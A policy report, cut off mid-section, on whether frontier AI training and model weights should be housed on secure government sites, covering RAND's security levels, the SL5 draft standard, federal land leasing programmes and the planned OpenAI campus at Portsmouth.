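# Should frontier AI training and model weights be housed on secure government sites?

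## What would be housed, and the arrangements to choose from

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models and run them in data centres they own or rent. Since 2024 some US officials, researchers and AI companies have proposed moving part of this work onto federal land, into the national laboratories or into a government-directed project. Others want it to stay in private hands because they distrust military involvement or fear that one institution would gain too much power.

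Before a developer begins a large training run for a model that a rival state would want to steal, the company, and perhaps the government, has to decide where to train the model and where to store it afterward.

### What a thief would take

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers there are, how large they are, and how they connect. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation, which the model learns in training. The developer's machines process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 AI and security specialists for its study of weight theft. At that size, a defender has some hope of noticing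 a copy as it leaves over a network, though the weights would still fit on a few portable drives.

Frontier training means a training run that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. President Biden's January 2025 executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines it similarly, requiring that the model roughly match or surpass the state of the art at the time in either performance or the computing used to develop it. This threshold rises as the field advances, so a site for frontier training has to grow too, or it will end up housing older models that a rival has less reason to steal.

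Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The weights must be loaded on the machines that do this, and a company with many customers needs many machines to answer requests that arrive over the internet. RAND noted that this need for constant availability limits how a company can isolate a commercial model. Even if a government site housed the training run, the weights could be exposed a few months later, once the company copied them to the data centres that serve its customers. A model kept for internal use is easier to isolate, though the developer's researchers would still want to query it all day.

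RAND concentrated on the weights because nearly all of a model's cost goes into producing them. Its figures are for 2023 models, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it matters more than the exact amounts. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who had the weights of such a model would need only its architecture, which an engineer can memorize and which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

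A developer cannot recall stolen model weights. The original files stay in place when they are copied, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can run the copy without contacting the developer again. Account bans, monitoring and filters on dangerous requests are mostly separate from the weights, so the stolen copy lacks them. It does keep the refusals the developer trained into the model, but anyone who holds the weights can train those away. The nearest remedy is to train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete. RAND counted one definite leak of this kind and a second that is debatable, both involving models near the frontier at the time. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

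Weights are only part of what a rival might want. RAND left training data, source code and architecture out of its study, though it called protecting them crucial. A locked building also does little to protect ideas that employees can remember.

### Land, security and control

A decision-maker can have government land, government-grade security or government control without the other two. People who argue about "secure government sites" often conflate the three.

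Leasing federal land to an AI company makes the government its landlord, but does not by itself provide guards or network monitoring. When the Department of Energy (DOE) invited companies to build AI data centres on its Oak Ridge reservation in Tennessee, applicants were expected to pay for, build and operate the facilities themselves, as World Nuclear News reported in *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie (2026), says that federal leases give the agency inspection rights and require the developer to restore the land when the lease ends, while private ground leases usually demand less on both counts.

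A secure site has to protect against break-ins, hacking and spies on the staff. RAND grades security on five levels, and the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Being on federal land does not determine a site's level, and a company could train its model inside a nuclear weapons laboratory with only ordinary research security. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that these laboratories run classified weapons systems on closed networks, which are not immune to attack either, while AI training pipelines, scientific computing clusters and shared cloud tools often run in less restricted environments.

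Control is the power to decide what the developer trains, who may use the result and on what terms. A government can hold that power through a contract or a statute without owning the building that houses the models. Owning the land may give it very little say over them.

### Six arrangements

Six combinations cover most of what people have proposed. The table runs from the least state involvement to the most.

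| Arrangement | Who owns the land | Who guards it | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private site | The company or its landlord | The company | The company |
| Leased federal land | The US government | The company, unless the lease provides otherwise | The company |
| Government-secured private facility | Either | The company, to standards that the government sets and checks | The company |
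| Government-hosted copy | The government | The government and its contractors | The company, before the copy arrives; the government then decides how to use it |
| Government project | Usually the government | The government | The government |
| Multinational facility | A host state or several states | The member states, by agreement | A joint body of the member states |

By default, moving from a private site to leased federal land changes only who owns the land. The reasons for moving may have more to do with electricity and permits than with espionage.

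In a government-secured private facility, the company goes on running its own models while officials set the security requirements and check that the company meets them. Classified cloud computing is similar. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud environment for secret nuclear data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services. A month later Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos would run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for intelligence material. In both cases private technology operates under government security rules, but the work is the government's own, and neither announcement was about guarding a developer's unreleased weights.

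There is a working example of a government-hosted copy. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at three weapons laboratories. The laboratory protects its own copy, but OpenAI had trained o3 elsewhere and was serving it to ordinary customers from commercial data centres at the same time, so a thief could have tried to steal the weights from OpenAI's systems instead. Weights are only as safe as the least protected copy, so a hosted copy does more to give the government secure use of a model than to keep the model from anyone else.

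In a government project, the state directs frontier development, and companies either merge into it or work as its contractors. Officials would then decide which models to train as well as how to secure them. A multinational facility spreads ownership or governance over several states, which would have to agree on who guards the machines, whom to vet and how to settle disputes about what to train. The table lists it last because it involves more governments than a national project, but this placement is slightly arbitrary, since each government might hold less power.

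A developer can also use different arrangements at different stages. It might train a model at a government-secured facility, put a copy of the model on a laboratory's classified machine and serve the public from its own data centres. The decision is then which stage needs the strongest protection, and for how long.

### What a national laboratory is

Outside organisations run all but one of the 17 national laboratories. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns them, and the system dates back to research spending before the Second World War and to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The National Laboratory System*. Under the model described in DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, the government pays, and a university, another non-profit body or an industrial firm operates the laboratory under a management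 contract. At Los Alamos, the operator is the company Triad National Security. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself, according to DOE's *Office of Science Laboratories*.

DOE gives two main reasons for the model. Contractors can attract leading scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory, and the department can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. The first reason would apply fairly strongly to AI researchers. The model also shows that a government project does not have to make its staff civil servants.

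The laboratories differ a good deal. Ten belong to DOE's Office of Science. Three others (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) do nuclear weapons work, among other things, for the NNSA. A proposal to keep model weights "at a national laboratory" therefore still has to specify which laboratory and which network within it.

### Clearances, and private companies that hold them

Classified sites depend heavily on vetting people. US officials classify information at three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Acronyms and Definitions*, applies Top Secret to information whose unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a category of classified material, not a higher level. It covers intelligence that concerns or derives from sources,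 methods or analysis and that needs protection inside special access systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. Someone with a "Top Secret/SCI" clearance therefore holds two permissions, one for the level and one for the category.

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. Before seeing any, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know that particular information for the job. DOE has a counterpart, the Q authorisation, which extends to Top Secret nuclear weapons data. People who are not US citizens can get only a limited authorisation, up to Secret. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so if a developer moved its training into a Top Secret facility, some of the people who build the model could not work on it there.

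Private companies can hold clearances too, and defence contractors routinely do classified work in their own buildings. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company, and the company must need classified information to meet a real government requirement. It must be a US organisation with a record of lawful conduct, and foreign owners must not have so much influence over it that access would harm the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personal clearances. The company also needs separate government approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material on its premises. The government can end the clearance if the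 company no longer needs access.

The sponsorship condition is the obstacle for an AI developer. Private buildings have long operated under government security rules, but the system exists to protect the government's secrets. Outside the nuclear field, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and a company's commercial weights do not normally qualify. A developer therefore cannot get government-grade protection for its own product by asking for a facility clearance. It would need a classified contract that covers the model, or the government would have to create some other legal basis.

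### How the question arose

The proposals came close together. RAND published its study of weight security in 2024, and that June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI and national security, on 24 October. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on federal sites for AI data centres, on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. On 30 January OpenAI announced that it would put a model on Venado, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). In April, under President Trump, the Department of Energy (DOE) listed 16 candidate sites in a request for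 information from industry. Trump revoked Biden's order that July, according to notes in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, but DOE kept looking for companies to build on its land.

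## How much security weights need, and which parts only a government can supply

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. Good commercial security keeps out most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service that has made one company's model a priority is much harder to stop. The security argument for government sites is mostly about defending against that kind of attacker.

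### How RAND built its scale

Much of the later work uses the five security levels that RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 people for the report. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, and six were government security specialists. The rest came from the security industry, had previously worked at AI companies, or studied insider threats.

The team listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and armed break-ins. They included a method if attackers had used it on real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

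RAND then divided attackers into five classes by their resources. For each class, the experts scored each method from 1 to 5 on the chance that one operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company. Each class has a matching security level. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Eight of the 38 methods were feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that worries only about criminals could overlook them.

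These scores are rough. RAND described them as a centre of mass of expert opinion, not a calculated average, and its experts agreed far less about strong attackers than about weak ones. The scale is therefore least reliable for the strongest attackers, who matter most to the case for government sites.

### From "help" to a government site

At SL5, weights that are not serving customers sit on an isolated network, in a room that nobody enters unsupervised and from which even authorised staff cannot take much data. Software and hardware come only from the organisation itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, because the attackers it is meant to stop may have techniques years ahead of public knowledge and will probably get through some layers. The weights also need protection equivalent to what the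 government requires for Top Secret/SCI material.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would likely take help from the national security community. A government site is a natural next proposal, and Aschenbrenner argued the same year that only a government could secure the most advanced AI.

RAND's study doesn't support that step. A private building can have equivalent protection, and defence contractors already do classified work in their own buildings. The study covered only measures that AI companies could take, so it never compared a government site with a private one.

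Government custody has also failed before, so a developer can't treat it as a guarantee of security. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, alongside Google and Microsoft. These breaches don't show that the agencies are easier to breach than companies, since foreign spies presumably try harder to get into them.

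The experts disagreed: some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest ones. If the SL3 measures are enough, a company can protect its weights alone. Moving the weights to a government site would achieve little, except perhaps some delay, if no system can seriously hinder the strongest attackers. A government site makes the most difference if strong defences do work but depend on something that companies cannot get for themselves.

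### Plans for a site that meets SL5

The SL5 Task Force published a much more concrete plan in March 2026, in a preliminary draft called *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier AI companies and with government specialists. Its draft plans for defending against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is for US companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. They can only do that if they start on the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, years earlier.

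The design has an isolated network for training, research and internal use. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility and can run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The building follows the government's specifications for rooms that hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding blocks radio emissions that an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct data. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

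All of this can happen on private land. In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and a private vetting scheme takes the place of government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues do identify places where this may fall short:

- Private background checks can use only sources that are lawfully open to private investigators. Adequate vetting may require a classified contract, an arrangement for sharing information, or a new law.
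- The NSA certifies network encryptors to a higher standard than the one in the draft, but only the government and its contractors have access to them.
- The Trusted Foundry programme, which could supply some secure components, is closed to private companies unless they are contracting for the government.

They also leave open whether a self-certified site offers much assurance compared with a government-accredited one. A government contract could help a company close these gaps without leaving its own building.

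RAND has become more optimistic about running trained models securely. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that operators could build today with proven technology. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system, mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified, and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The facility would run models that a developer had trained elsewhere, like the copy of o3 at Los Alamos but with much stronger protection. Because its connections are limited, its software is fixed and few people may enter, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is still a design, and RAND urges others to begin prototypes.

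Training is harder to protect. A long training run regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with what happens in a training cluster and finds that the standards were not designed for one. Most of the traffic flows between chips inside the cluster, where there are few places to inspect it, and the volume may be too great for ordinary monitoring tools. The standards include SP 800-53, the main federal catalogue of security controls, so an agency that relied on it to train a frontier model on its own land would have the same gaps to fill as a company.

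### How a slow connection protects a large file

One measure in the task force's draft is a hardware cap on all outgoing traffic, which slows theft because the weights are so large. If they fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a thief could send them out over a 1 gigabit-per-second link in about 4.4 hours. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days. The cap slows the transfer even if nobody has noticed the theft, and the delay gives defenders more time to notice it. The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could lift a software limit.

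RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very damaging to that work.

Part of the disagreement may depend on what the model is used for. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers reading answers on their screens but far too little for a popular public service. It could also constrain a company whose AI agents exchange large amounts of work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or moving data-intensive systems inside it. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must leave the enclave, and they have not settled on a figure for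 the cap.

The doubts about effectiveness have some basis too. A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a thief who accepts a less precise copy has fewer bytes to move. The capped link still carries almost 11 gigabytes a day, which is ample for source code and research notes.

### Who can supply what

The requirements sort roughly as follows.

| Who can supply it | Requirements |
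|---|---|
| A company with enough money | Isolated network, shielded rooms, guards and searches, hardware caps on outgoing data, signed code, private vetting, commercial break-in tests |
| The state, wherever the building is | Background checks that use government records, warnings drawn from intelligence, tests by state hackers, NSA-certified encryptors, official accreditation |
| The state, at a site that it guards | Defence against military force |
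| Nobody yet | AI chips with every protection in the draft standard, reliable detection of data that an attacker has poisoned |

The largest group of security measures is those a developer can buy, though some take years to obtain. Chip makers have to design security features into the silicon, so a developer has to request them long before it places an order. Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial chips fall short, partly because their makers do not try to defend against attackers with physical access.

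Very few threats require a state-guarded site. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes armed break-in and military takeover. Private guards can deal with some break-ins, but no company could hold a building against an army. Military takeover seems an unlikely way to steal weights inside the United States. Wartime sabotage is easier to imagine, and military protection would matter more against it.

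The most developed security case for government ownership is mainly about money and incentives. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the strongest states, and that one that can is unlikely to appear without US government support. Companies bear only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages their models, and a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not.

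Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities used only for inference. These would test the technology and could house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that securing it was critical. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them jointly with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories, and the Defense Department would help with physical security.

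The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it supports public funding or a rule that binds every developer, and either could bring SL5 to a company's own building. Government ownership becomes more attractive if taxpayers are covering most of the bill anyway, or if several companies need to share one very expensive site. Much of Nevo's programme doesn't depend on ownership. It includes quarterly test attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using methods that commercial testers cannot replicate, as well as better staff screening and faster clearances so that companies can receive classified warnings. Nevo wants the Commerce Department to map the supply chains for AI hardware and software, an idea that also appears in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, together with measures to discourage buying components from China.

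### What this protection costs

The largest drawback of isolation is that the model cannot serve the public. The task force's network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that also wants to sell access would still need less protected copies elsewhere. RAND recommended developing a hardened device that would hold the weights and answer requests without releasing them, but in 2024 this still needed research.

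Research would also slow down. Programmers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, which is how a lot of AI research gets done. Training runs spread over several data centres would be a particular problem, because enclaves in different places may not connect directly. Any transfer too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training infeasible. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

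These drawbacks come from isolation, so a developer would face all of them whether it used a government site or its own.

### Know-how

A rival with enough computing power could steal a developer's methods instead of its weights and train its own model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends the five levels to such methods.

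Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind could steal the missing ones and do the same work with about a third of the computing power.

The report lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge. The people its researchers consulted rated spying through human contacts and exploiting weaknesses in the developer's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An idea worth years of work may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so capping the bandwidth of a network connection will not stop it from leaking.

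The main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that doing this against the strongest states would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some of these measures may need government support. They also expect the measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does. A government site might make them easier to enforce, since the weapons laboratories have practised them for decades, but researchers would still attend conferences and change jobs.

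### Getting the help without moving

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025). On laboratory security, it asked for classified communication channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. The government could provide all of these without moving the company's models.

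A regulator could go further and make companies protect their weights. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up four options for AI:

| Option | How it would work | Security, in the researchers' judgement | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
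| Government-enforced standards | A new law binds every developer of high-risk models, with inspections, break-in tests by the government and power to suspend operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet a standard before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers agree on a standard, and outside auditors check it | Medium to low | Low |
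| Voluntary collaboration | Developers choose their own practices and can get intelligence, vetting and break-in tests from the government | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed guesses about regimes that do not exist yet, but the ranking is plausible and bears directly on the choice of site. Mitch and colleagues think that only government-enforced standards have much chance of defending every high-risk developer against hostile states. A law imposing those standards would in effect extend the government-secured private facility described earlier to the whole industry. Anthropic's requests are closest to voluntary collaboration, which places the fewest demands on companies and is rated the least effective.

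An enforceable regime needs a standard, and the official one is incomplete. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, released a draft, SP 800-239, and took comments on it until 25 September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), as the draft is titled, covers the computing environment, including stolen credentials, tampered firmware and attacks through prompts, and mentions that some high-security sites can cap the traffic through their gateways. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. The parts still to come include staff vetting and physical protection, where companies are most likely to need the government's help.

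## What federal land and the national laboratories have offered so far

A government that wants AI companies to spend more on security can require it by law or offer them something in exchange. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed such an exchange in *Special Compute Zones*. The federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would commit to security strong enough to resist state hackers.

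A faster start is valuable to AI companies because their chips cost far more than the electricity they use. IFP put the yearly capital cost of one Nvidia H100 chip in a data centre at about $11,250, and its yearly electricity at about $550. A company therefore loses much more when its chips sit waiting for a grid connection than when it pays a high price for power. A new transmission line takes ten years to build on average. IFP reasoned that companies would accept expensive security in exchange for an earlier start. If the leading companies all took the deal, none would fall behind its rivals.

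IFP's plan suggested building on federal land, at coal plants that were closing, or at existing nuclear sites. A company that accepted government help would have had to meet the security conditions wherever it built. As a baseline, IFP listed existing federal standards, including the Pentagon's strictest certification for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. It conceded that these standards would not fully protect a data centre against the most sophisticated attackers, and wanted government agencies to help with test attacks, background checks and guarded hardware shipments.

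### Biden's conditions and their repeal

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed shortly before IFP published its plan, offered a version of the same trade. It directed the Defense Department and DOE each to find at least three sites, if possible, by the end of February 2025. Companies would aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. They would own their data centres, pay market rent and cover every cost, from the agencies' environmental reviews to demolition. They would also have to procure enough new clean power to match the data centres' consumption hour by hour. Nuclear power counted as clean, and so did gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

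The security terms were the most specific that any federal land programme for AI has had. The departments were to write leases or contracts that required:

- compliance with cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, covering everything that a company developed or stored at the site, including model weights
- an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on testing models for national security risks
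- disclosure of investors, and limits on any whom the departments considered a security risk
- government access to the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's

The last of these came closest to the state control that some critics fear, though it gave officials no say over what a company trained.

It is unclear how much protection the order would have provided, because the departments had discretion over the terms and NIST still had to identify the standards. NIST's own draft for AI data centres came too late for the first tenants, who might have had to meet only ordinary federal standards. The order also didn't assume that weights would stay on the site, since the departments were to judge bidders partly on their plans for commercialising the weights. But read literally, the security duty covered any weights a company developed there, so it might also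 have applied to copies elsewhere.

IFP criticised the order for relying entirely on clean power, for lacking a full plan to speed up permits, and for security requirements it considered too weak. On 23 July 2025, President Trump replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which addressed the first two complaints by dropping the clean power rule and telling agencies to shorten environmental reviews. The new order kept federal land open to data centres.

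It also revoked Biden's order and kept none of the four security duties above. The new order's only security condition on land concerns military bases, where leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". That appears to protect the base and its personnel, not to set a standard for a tenant's computer network. A project that protects national security can qualify for federal help, but so can any data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. Any further protection would have to come from DOE's ordinary powers as a landlord.

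### Four sites, and what DOE asked of bidders

In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its 16 candidate sites and made plans to invite private developers to them. The results have been mixed:

- Savannah River, South Carolina: in July 2026 NNSA (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre. It would come with about 2 gigawatts of generation, from gas at first and nuclear later. Amentum does not have a final lease, and any agreement still has to pass safety and security evaluations.
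- Paducah, Kentucky: the investment company Brookfield will develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra Energy will build its power supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). DOE expects construction to finish in 2031.
- Oak Ridge, Tennessee: Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that DOE was turning down the proposals it had received, at least for now. It had not ruled out data centres there later.
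- Idaho National Laboratory: its status is unclear. DOE's July 2026 announcements on Savannah River and Paducah mention no developer for it.

The Savannah River and Paducah announcements don't name an AI developer as a tenant, so these sites may never house frontier training. Brookfield and Amentum could use them for ordinary commercial work instead.

In May 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, advised DOE to treat the sites as an opportunity to improve security, by prioritising it when choosing sites and by developing controls that went beyond commercial standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) argued that the data centres would become prime targets for theft and sabotage as AI systems grew more powerful.

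When the Department of Energy invited bids to lease land at Oak Ridge that autumn, it did not make security a separate factor in ranking them. It planned to give most weight to the return to the government and the bidder's finances. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) treats the lease as a real estate transaction and notes that the two areas on offer have "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". One area lies outside the laboratory's fence, on both sides of a state highway. The other is next to a museum and a visitor centre that are open to people every day.

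DOE did keep some security powers. Bidders had to be US organisations with majority domestic ownership and control, and DOE would keep reviewing them for foreign influence throughout the lease. Construction had to meet DOE's security requirements, and DOE could forbid structures or activities that harmed its site's security. These rules make it harder for a hostile state to own or build the facility, but they don't set a security standard for the network where a tenant would keep its weights.

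### Portsmouth

The largest project on DOE land was at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio that was not among the four. It had been on the original list of 16, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In November 2025 DOE proposed leasing out 189 acres of the site. The Department of Energy's *CX-270875* (2025), a short environmental notice, bases the lease partly on rules for transferring land at defence nuclear sites for economic development. By April 2026 Pike County Portsmouth DC, a company, had leased the 189 acres for AI and cloud data centres, according to the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026).

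The developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank. It isn't clear that SB Energy would have met the domestic ownership rule at Oak Ridge, so DOE's terms may differ between sites.

In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing at the site, to train frontier models and meet demand for its products. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. If the project reaches its full size, some of the most valuable weights in the world could be on or next to federal land.

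Much of the campus will be on private land. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* describes a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the Department of Energy (DOE) site. The federal lease covers 189 acres, where DOE expected the first phase to go, according to its *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). On those figures, federal land makes up less than a tenth of the campus, though later phases could add more. OpenAI could move a model off federal land without leaving the campus, so a security rule that applied only to the federal part would be easy to avoid.

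Even if DOE's lease included a duty to protect model weights, that duty would probably bind OpenAI only if SB Energy wrote it into its own leases with OpenAI's affiliate. DOE's lease would bind SB Energy's affiliate directly. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, Nvidia will supply the computing hardware, and OpenAI will be the tenant. Baxtel's industry directory entry *SB Energy* lists 17 leases with an OpenAI affiliate, one for each building.

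The tenant could change too. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of the leases, up to $105 billion in payments. If OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia might take over a lease or help find another tenant. A security requirement meant to last 20 years would have to bind whoever occupies the building.

There are no known public terms for protecting model weights at Portsmouth. OpenAI's announcement covers electricity, water, jobs and community grants. A Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet lists commitments on power, grid costs, cleanup and employment, and SB Energy's permit notice covers construction and wetlands. Pike County (2026) published a term sheet dated 18 November for public comment, whose main financial terms cover tax exemptions and payments to schools and local governments. The department's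 notices give the acreage, purpose and legal basis of its lease. The lease itself could contain security clauses, and OpenAI has good reason not to publicise its defences.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the campus will come to SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Some of the public plans make SL5 harder to reach. The campus will serve OpenAI's customers as well as train models, so the company would have to run a separate, isolated network there for its most sensitive models. Construction crews will also work near operating data halls for about four years. Any decision to include shielded rooms in the first buildings would have to come soon, because such rooms are hard to add to a finished building.

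### Why companies want the land

AI companies have asked for federal land mainly because they hope to build faster on it. Anthropic recommended letting developers build on federal land as well as private land where this helps with permits. It also wanted faster construction of transmission lines and quicker grid connections. OpenAI's proposals to the White House in March 2025 included "AI economic zones", where governments would speed up permitting.

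Federal land has some advantages for a builder. DOE's old enrichment plants used a great deal of electricity, and the one at Portsmouth still has power lines and a water system. DOE told bidders that local zoning did not apply to the Oak Ridge land beside the laboratory, though it expected tenants on the other area to comply with it.

Whether federal land speeds up permits is less clear. IFP notes that energy projects on federal land automatically trigger a federal environmental review, which has slowed many of them. At Oak Ridge, DOE could sign a lease before finishing its review, but only on condition that the project passed. Companies can also get help with permits on private land. Portsmouth's data centre is in FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes deadlines for them without waiving any laws. SB Energy applied for help with a wetlands permit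 on the private part of the campus, and stated that it was not asking for DOE's support with permits at that time.

Local opposition can slow a project or raise its cost. Pounds reported that two-year moratoriums on data centres were going into effect in Anderson and Roane counties, around Oak Ridge, although neither applied inside the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a Knoxville environmental group, had called for an 18-month national pause. The only reason DOE's spokesman gave for turning down the proposals was that the department was concentrating on Portsmouth and Paducah, so it is hard to know whether the opposition mattered.

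Pike County, Ohio, has been negotiating payments in place of property taxes. Its term sheet proposes a 15-year exemption for each building in return for payments of $1.5 billion if SB Energy completes all 17. The project is also subject to state regulation. Data Center Frontier cited local reports from July that Ohio's environmental agency had found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species.

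The federal government can also seek to end leases it has already granted. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* reports that the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up their federal leases. State attorneys general and members of Congress argue that it lacked the authority to do so. If the courts allow it, a later administration could use the same method against a data centre. A developer planning to spend 20 years on a site therefore has a reason to prefer private land, or at least to keep part of the campus on it.

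### What the laboratories can run themselves

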